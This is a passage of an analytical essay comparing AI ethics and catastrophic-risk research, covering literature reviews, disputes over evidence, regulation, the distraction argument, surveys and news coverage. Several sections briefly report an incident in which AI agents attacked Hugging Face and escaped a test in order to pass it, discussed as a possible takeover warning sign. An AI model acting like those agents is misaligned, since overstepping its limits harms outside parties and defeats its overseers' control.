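Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they are not peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. This removes much of catastrophic-risk research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes much of the existential-risk thinking at the time as informally written and non-technical, and much of it still appears on forums and company websites. Their study also leaves out the books, law journals and advocacy reports where much AI ethics work appears. It is therefore better evidence about two topics within computer science than about the people who argued over the letters of 2023.

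Published safety research looks quite different from the field's public image. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large research databases in November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They read 383 papers in full and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how a program can classify images correctly after training on mislabelled ones. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers on existential risk.

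Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They fear that equating AI safety with existential risk will put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could lead people who doubt the existential risk to resist sensible precautions.

Some of this breadth comes from how they searched. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term for methods that work well on noisy data. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out forums and most preprints, as they acknowledge, so they were least likely to find existential-risk research where it is most common. The review shows that people can do much safety work without holding a view about extinction, but it can't show how many self-described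 AI safety researchers are motivated by concern about extinction.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider an even broader definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce the harms of AI as AI safety. Most of AI ethics would then belong to the field. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

In their next study, from 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh filled part of the gap by collecting papers from the websites of safety labs and individual researchers. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, sorting them by source instead of by keyword. Terms like "injustice" and "facial recognition" are typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. But the abstracts have grown more alike over the years, mostly because the safety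 papers have moved closer to the ethics ones. The fields may be converging, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent change may come from researchers in both fields using AI to help write their papers.

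## What do the two communities disagree about?

People often call AI ethics "near-term" and catastrophic-risk research "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels conflate four separate questions of degree: how advanced the AI systems are (capabilities), how far ahead their effects lie (impacts), how well researchers understand those effects (certainty), and how large the effects could be (extremity).

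The table places three issues on these scales. The placements are rough, and some people would dispute them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | today's systems | now, with effects that may last decades | fairly high | many people lose jobs they deserved |
| Autonomous weapons | today's systems and better ones | now and for decades | mixed | from single deaths to a large war |
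| Loss of control over AI | mostly systems beyond today's | uncertain, possibly permanent | low | up to human extinction |

Hiring software and loss of control differ widely in most columns, so the two labels seem natural. Autonomous weapons fit neither label well. Writers usually list them among near-term issues, although the weapons' effects could be very large and very long-lasting.

The labels can also lead people to overlook important research on the later effects of fairly ordinary systems. If a present-day hiring program keeps a group out of good jobs for a generation, the resulting inequality may outlast the program by decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone have focused much of their own work on such effects because few others were studying them.

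The labels sometimes lead people to answer an argument that nobody made. In 2016 Etzioni cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

The two communities' concerns differ even less in time frame now than they did in 2020. Prospect reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a belief that makes catastrophic risk a near-term concern.

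Bristow and colleagues similarly argue that people's views on AI are too varied for two opposing camps to represent accurately. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, and two camps cover only two of them. People with mixed views may keep quiet because they think nobody else in their community shares those views. Bristow and colleagues therefore encourage "surprising validators", people who say openly when they agree with the other side. They also suggest testing disputed claims empirically where possible, which is easier for some of the disagreements below than for others.

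### What counts as evidence for a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, told NDTV in September 2026 that extinction isn't a credible risk. She asked why the debate centres on one future event instead of the evidence. She recalled that Altman had thought OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release, and that it now seems quaint.

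Human extinction has no past cases to study, so catastrophic-risk researchers look for smaller failures that resemble the catastrophe they fear. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She feared that future agents would hide their actions better, so there might be no clearer warning in time.

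A journalist writing in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* interpreted the same incident very differently. She wrote that the agents were doing their assigned job, which was to pass a test, and that people shouldn't attribute intentions to them. This is a fair warning, but the classic argument about losing control doesn't require malicious intentions either. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity because people might switch it off and because it can use their resources. Agents that attack another company to pass a test are a small example of the same pattern.

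How much the incident should change someone's mind about the larger danger depends on how much more likely they think such an incident is if the danger is real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and that an incident like this is three times as likely if that is going to happen. The incident should raise their estimate to about 14 percent. If they think such incidents are equally likely either way, their estimate should stay at 5 percent. Two people can therefore accept every fact in the investigators' report and still draw different conclusions.

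Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork that only looks mathematical. They are far less reliable than an insurer's estimate of house fires. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, so the lack of a reliable estimate is not a reason to ignore it.

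Past predictions offer a little evidence. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, at first didn't take seriously Amodei's forecast that AI would take over software engineers' work, but he now lets AI write his code, according to Reporter.gr's *AI*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. He credits the safety movement with remarkable foresight about technology, but adds that this success doesn't make its more speculative predictions true.

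### How capable will AI systems become?

Gebru doubts that the companies are close to building anything like superintelligence. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Gil Duran (2026) that she keeps having to explain to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks developers are selling faulty, unreliable products as if they were all-knowing.

Prospect adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an arbitrary idea, because its proponents count abilities that they can measure and sell, such as mathematics, and leave out others, such as empathy. The magazine contrasts AGI with successful systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. However, a system could be dangerous without meeting any definition of AGI. For example, one that was superb at breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it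 had no empathy.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work belongs to neither community, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and thinks the series will eventually surpass human intelligence.

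Alexander's comparison of existing models is hard to dispute, but his conclusion also depends on progress continuing for long enough. Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to expect uneven progress. A system that designs drugs has to wait for clinical trials, while one that looks for software flaws can try thousands of ideas in an afternoon. Uneven progress might still be dangerous, depending on which abilities come first.

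Some sceptics have spoken too soon. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Nation notes that the agents were persistent and well coordinated, though they didn't show superhuman intelligence. The attack also suggests that Gebru's complaint about unreliable products is compatible with the fear of powerful ones, since the agents were capable enough to do harm and too unreliable to trust.

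### How much should future people count?

Some of the disagreement is moral, so no experiment will settle it. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who believes in helping the worst-off first has reason to work on social justice whatever they think about AI's future. Others believe that people owe more to those alive today than to those who may live later.

Longtermists, by contrast, can place great value on even a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average. By this reasoning, this reduction would be better than a project certain to save half a million people today. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, especially since nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a million or not at all.

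Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the wider tradition behind such reasoning. According to *TESCREAL*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, they coined that term in 2023 to stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are hopes or expectations about enhanced humans, superhuman machines, and new kinds of minds that spread through space. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

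Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a moral outlook rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures.

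In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything, since it covers loosely connected beliefs. An effective altruist, for example, can give money for malaria nets without wanting to settle space. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* answers an earlier book by Torres. Belfield concedes that many of the book's criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's, avoid them.

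The history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, and their methods still work. But this history is a good reason to ask whose lives a grand plan for humanity would improve, and who would have no say in it. Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems for defined tasks makes sense regardless of this history. Yudkowsky, whose community they criticise, would presumably welcome it, because he doesn't want anyone to build a superintelligence.

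The case for preventing an AI catastrophe does not depend on longtermism. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is 80 million lives. That would justify a great deal of effort even if we gave no weight to future people. Longtermism matters most when the chance of catastrophe is tiny, so for larger risks the main dispute is about how likely catastrophe is.

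### Is the danger the system or its owners?

Critics like Gebru think the main danger of AI is the power it gives its owners. She thinks developers' warnings imply that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. The historian Jill Lepore told Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, that technology companies shouldn't manage such risky technology without public oversight. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns that writing rules for a "future fantasy" would mean overlooking who really holds power.

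Catastrophic-risk researchers can reply that better owners wouldn't make a system easier to control. If a public agency had trained OpenAI's agents in the same way, the agents could have escaped from the same test. Ownership would still matter if control improved, however, because a perfectly obedient system would make a ruthless owner more powerful as well as protecting that owner from accidents.

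One way to tell the two dangers apart is to ask what would happen if a system did exactly what its owner wanted. Mass surveillance would still do harm, but the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened. Many cases involve both, for example when a company trying to beat its rivals releases a system it doesn't fully understand.

People can still disagree about the remedy. A government might reduce the risk of losing control of AI by treating it as a secret military technology. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security can take decisions about it out of public debate. She wants citizens to help decide which technologies companies should build and who is responsible for them.

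### Who benefits from the rules developers ask for?

People who want less AI regulation and people who want more both make the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks wants less. In October 2025, as the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an industry-funded body to test new models. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won.

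Sacks's point about compliance costs holds even if nobody means to favour large companies. If testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing, and a company with $20 million would spend all of it. Large firms can also influence common standards more easily, as Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the outside auditors would have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Such ties would matter, as they would for the accord's auditors.

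Gebru uses the same phrase to mean something else. Two days after the White House accord, she said that technology leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that existing laws wouldn't make them liable, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She fears that the rules will be too light for large companies, whereas Sacks worries about the burden on small ones. Her description fits the accord, which has no penalties, while his would fit an expensive licence that every developer had to buy.

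Gebru also thinks that politicians write hasty and poor laws because they rely on companies' press releases instead of consulting independent experts (summarized in MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*). Emily Bender similarly complains, according to Prospect, that journalists believe people in the industry too readily and treat critics as professional sceptics. She wants many more kinds of expertise to balance the companies' growing power. Companies can shape the rules without deceiving anyone if lawmakers learn about AI mainly from them.

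Hooker told NDTV that a few large companies were claiming the right to set the pace for everybody else, which would leave others with less access to AI. She also said that a company can't call for a halt and then treat itself as the only one responsible enough to continue. As the co-founder of a smaller company, she has a commercial interest of her own, but her objection is fair. She further claimed that a slowdown would be largely cosmetic because capable models are already in use. This is only partly right, because slowing development could delay more dangerous models, even though it wouldn't stop people from misusing existing ones.

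Some critics think the warnings are simply advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. But investors sold AI shares in alarm on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. An index of chip stocks fell 6 percent, and shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

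Big Technology concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. The fall in share prices is much weaker evidence against the claim that the warnings were aimed at regulatory capture, because a leading developer might accept a smaller market in return for rules that kept out its rivals.

### What developers did when governments proposed laws

Developers' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their essays. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. The company did not want the law to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

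In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

The next year Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have little reason to support this threshold, although it might support a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

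Developers have also paid for opposing campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This makes an industry-wide plan unlikely, but a single company could still be seeking rules that suit it.

The legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would go much further than SB 53, because it would let the authorities block a model. According to Hot Air, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. Such a law doesn't fit well with Gebru's picture of companies that want to police themselves, since Anthropic would have to obey it too. It fits Sacks's picture better, because a rich company can best afford the tests. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier,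 keeping existing liability in place, and barring auditors with financial ties to the companies they check.

### When smaller harms add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns about AI were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this contrast overlooks one way a civilization could collapse. In the usual account, which she calls decisive risk, an extremely powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe. In accumulative risk, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

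A society that only a once-in-a-century shock could bring down would have about an 18 percent chance of collapsing within 20 years. If distrust and poverty weakened it so much that a once-in-20-years shock was enough, the chance would rise to about 64 percent, even though shocks had not become more frequent.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a few companies control the most capable AI. People can't tell real recordings from fakes, and constant surveillance has made them distrust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and disinformation gets in the way of repairs. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

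In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many AI systems each damage one part of society, such as the news or the job market, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile. No single system could have caused all the harm. These systems are weaker than Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is so capable that it spreads its influence through every part of society.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. The scenario also depends on a very large cyberattack at the end, so small harms alone don't cause the catastrophe.

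Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that researchers should develop simulations and look for early signs that a society is becoming fragile. Until they do, it will be hard to say which harms add to existential risk. She accepts that some do not. Biased hiring software, for example, is unjust even if it never threatens civilization.

Kasirzadeh proposes different institutions for the two kinds of risk, and would combine them. For decisive risk, she suggests central international control, like the system for limiting nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. Under this plan, an official who investigates faked election videos or unstable automated trading would help reduce existential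 risk, whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

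## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Kasirzadeh's plan assumes that governments have time for both kinds of risk. Many AI ethics researchers doubt this. They make the distraction argument, which is that warnings about extinction take attention and resources away from people AI is already harming.

Gebru repeated this argument in September 2026, while Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news. She thinks extinction stories can distract people from both present harms and human accountability, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). MDZ lists biased algorithms and disinformation among her examples, and Fakti.bg adds opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies.

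Her point about accountability makes the argument stronger. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, a court can hold the bank responsible, but people who picture AI as an independent being may blame the machine instead. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote in DAIR's response to the pause letter (2023) that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies are saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

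*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an article in The Nation, applies the argument to war, citing the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The army has disputed his account. If he is right, the software did what its users wanted, so research on keeping AI under human control would not have helped the victims.

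Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral version of the argument. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She says that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. This is a good objection to waiting, whether or not talk of extinction distracts anyone, but someone can worry about extinction and still want to act on present harms.

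The rest of the distraction argument consists of several causal claims. Extinction warnings might make the public worry less about present harms, or they might take news coverage, money, researchers or lawmakers' time away from them. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws public concern away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online survey experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

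One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

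| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier survey | June survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 10 | not used | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The only clear effect left in the table is the rise of 0.18 in February, which points the other way because people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm too.

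The larger June survey did not find the fall again. Its published figures imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in perceived impact, so a small fall is possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely. However, June's participants were all American, so the survey could not have shown the effect if the headlines had mainly affected Britons in May.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of both about equally. A person who took the question literally would surely rate human extinction as having a greater impact than biased software, so the impact ratings may not measure exactly what Hoes and Gilardi intended.

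A survey like this can show whether reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about other harms, but not what happens after months of such headlines. Participants could also give every harm a high score, while newspaper editors have to choose which stories go on the front page. The ratings don't show whom participants would blame for a harm, so they don't test Gebru's point about accountability.

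*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". According to the University of Zurich, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Extinction warnings are also much more prominent now than in 2024. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64 percent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

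### What the news covers

Extinction made up a small part of the news about AI's harms between January 2022 and October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories, and an article could count in more than one.

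| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These figures make it hard to argue that talk of extinction drove present harms in general out of the news, but it may have displaced particular ones. Environmental damage, one of Bender's examples, appeared in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. An article about robots taking jobs could easily leave out exploited workers, Bender's other example.

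The counts also have weaknesses. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading almost three quarters of the articles they had selected. In a check of 1,060 summaries, GPT-4o put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. A short item at the bottom of a page counts as much as a front-page story. The totals also can't show what reporters would have written about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

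Coverage also varies by outlet. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones, and African outlets covered it less than those of any other region. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets and found that, within the same category of risk, left-leaning ones wrote about false information that could mislead voters, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI wiping out humankind.

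The counts end nearly two years before Coxon resigned. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes what followed as a frenzy in which reporters rarely asked how well founded the claims were. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

An interview with Sara Hooker from the same month shows how extinction can dominate coverage even when an expert wants to discuss other concerns. She told NDTV that she worried about misinformation, about AI agents with access to people's bank accounts, and above all about who gets to use and build AI, but the interview was titled *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*.

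Some catastrophic-risk researchers have conceded this point. Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), she wrote that media attention to advanced AI had done more harm than good, and that she would be happy for reporters to stop writing about superintelligence altogether and cover current systems instead.

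Some effective altruists argue that the warnings of 2023 drew attention to every kind of AI risk. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after that spring, and critics such as Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. But GPT-4 came out in the same weeks and made people curious about AI in general. Adjusting for general interest in AI leaves little clear effect in either direction. Searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly fewer searches about copyright.

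The new followers are ambiguous evidence too. Reporters called the critics for replies to the extinction warnings, so some people may have discovered Bender because she was arguing about extinction. Those arguments made her better known, but they took up time she could have spent on the harms she studies.

### Money and researchers

Krakovna saw no such trade-off in funding. In 2018 much of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors like Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, who were specifically interested in that problem and would probably not have funded work on existing systems instead. She described the two fields' funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

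Grants made soon after the warnings of 2023 fit her description. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year, up from about $330,000 a year under a three-year, $1 million grant in 2021. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. In November, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on work that included AI's present harms.

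This evidence is enough to rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much more. Both organisations have famous founders, and a lesser-known group might have fared worse. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may have been decided before the warnings. A better test would compare yearly totals for each field over a longer period and identify where new donors came from. New donors matter because a foundation funding AI work for the first time has to choose between the two fields, even if older donors do not.

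Krakovna expected little competition for researchers, because people who care mainly about social justice tend to study biased algorithms, while those who care mainly about the distant future tend to study superintelligence. That was plausible when research on advanced AI was a tiny field. It is less certain today, because a computer science student without a settled view can now find paid work in that field.

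### Lawmakers' time

A trade-off seems most likely in government, because a legislature can debate only so many bills a year. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

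The first big American AI policy after the extinction warnings of 2023 addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The executive order is better evidence than these bills, because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time.

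The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, looks more like a case of distraction. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international bodies were already dealing with the more immediate harms. It's also unlikely that Britain would have held the summit without the warnings about extreme risks, in which case those three roundtables did not displace discussion of present harms.

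American voluntary agreements have moved in a similar direction. The 2023 White House commitments asked companies to study harms such as bias, while the four layers of control in the 2026 accord are meant to catch dangerous behaviour by the models. This shift fits the distraction argument, but the attack on Hugging Face, which was also a present harm, is a simpler explanation.

### Is attention a fixed quantity?

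Both sides can be right if one means the share of attention that present harms get and the other means the amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 5 about extinction and 95 about present harms. After a year of alarming news, they publish 300 a month, 45 about extinction and 255 about present harms. Present harms' share of the coverage has fallen from 95 to 85 percent, but the number of articles about them has more than doubled.

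For a campaigner trying to reach the public, the amount of attention present harms receive matters more than their share of the total, since more coverage means more people read about them. The share matters more where the total can't grow, as in a parliamentary session or a television interview. The distraction argument is therefore more convincing about a particular week of news or a particular bill than about public concern over several years.

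In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects that critics want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future.

Little evidence supports the reverse claim either, that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction. Present harms get far more coverage, but that doesn't mean they reduce coverage of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines about immediate harms, but they report in detail only the effects of the extinction headlines.

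Talking about nearer harms may even help catastrophic-risk campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who wants strict controls on powerful models might therefore win more support by starting with these topics.

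### A safety researcher who quit over weapons

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, has answered Gebru by citing his own case. He says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and still ranks extinction as the greater concern. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) begins in January 2026, when he learned that Google sold cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He campaigned against those sales and soon also against a planned military contract.

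The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which Turner feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 colleagues signed his petition within a day or two. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google signed a deal that, by his account, restricted neither use, and he resigned.

Turner's case shows that a person can fear extinction and still give up a job over a nearer harm. Stuart Russell, who took existential risk seriously long before most academics, also spent over a decade campaigning against autonomous weapons. Such people would be hard to explain if everyone had a fixed amount of attention to divide between extinction and nearer harms.

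But other parts of the story support Gebru's argument. Turner asked many senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, and says nearly all declined. At a conference in Paris on safe and ethical AI, he found nobody else discussing the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which had become public that day. Russell told the audience that, if time allowed, he would try to poll the members of the association behind the conference on whether to support Anthropic. Turner says the poll never took place.

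Turner warns that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations. His account also doesn't show that thoughts of extinction kept anyone from helping. Senior people at a large company, or in a field that depends on governments, had other reasons to avoid a public fight with the Pentagon.

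## What has brought the two communities to act together, and what has kept them apart?

Turner's colleagues could sign his petition without sharing his fear of extinction. Several researchers think AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers could cooperate more widely in the same way, by looking for things that both want done. Joint campaigns since 2024 offer some evidence of when this works.

### What the proposals ask people to give up

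*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the split a mistake. Its proposal is the least demanding, because each side only has to accept that the other's field is relevant. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future have reason to help shape them. People who work on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study the long term.

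A law that lets officials inspect hiring software also trains inspectors and gets companies used to opening their records. Early rules can do lasting damage too, since an exemption that lobbyists win this year may be hard to remove in ten years.

Baum proposes dividing the field instead between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be allies, and could focus on persuading other researchers to care too. They could also work on technical problems that arise in any AI system, and help get more people who understand AI into government.

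Baum expects that talking mainly about present problems will often be worthwhile, because computer scientists and officials take them more seriously than future ones. Futurists would therefore concede more than presentists at first. He thinks they would gain later, because researchers who have learned to consider how today's AI affects people will probably do the same for future AI.

His dividing line is less useful in 2026, because developers rarely say they build AI for its own sake. The heads of the big companies say it will benefit society. Their critics dispute who gets to decide what counts as a benefit, and societalists can disagree with each other about that.

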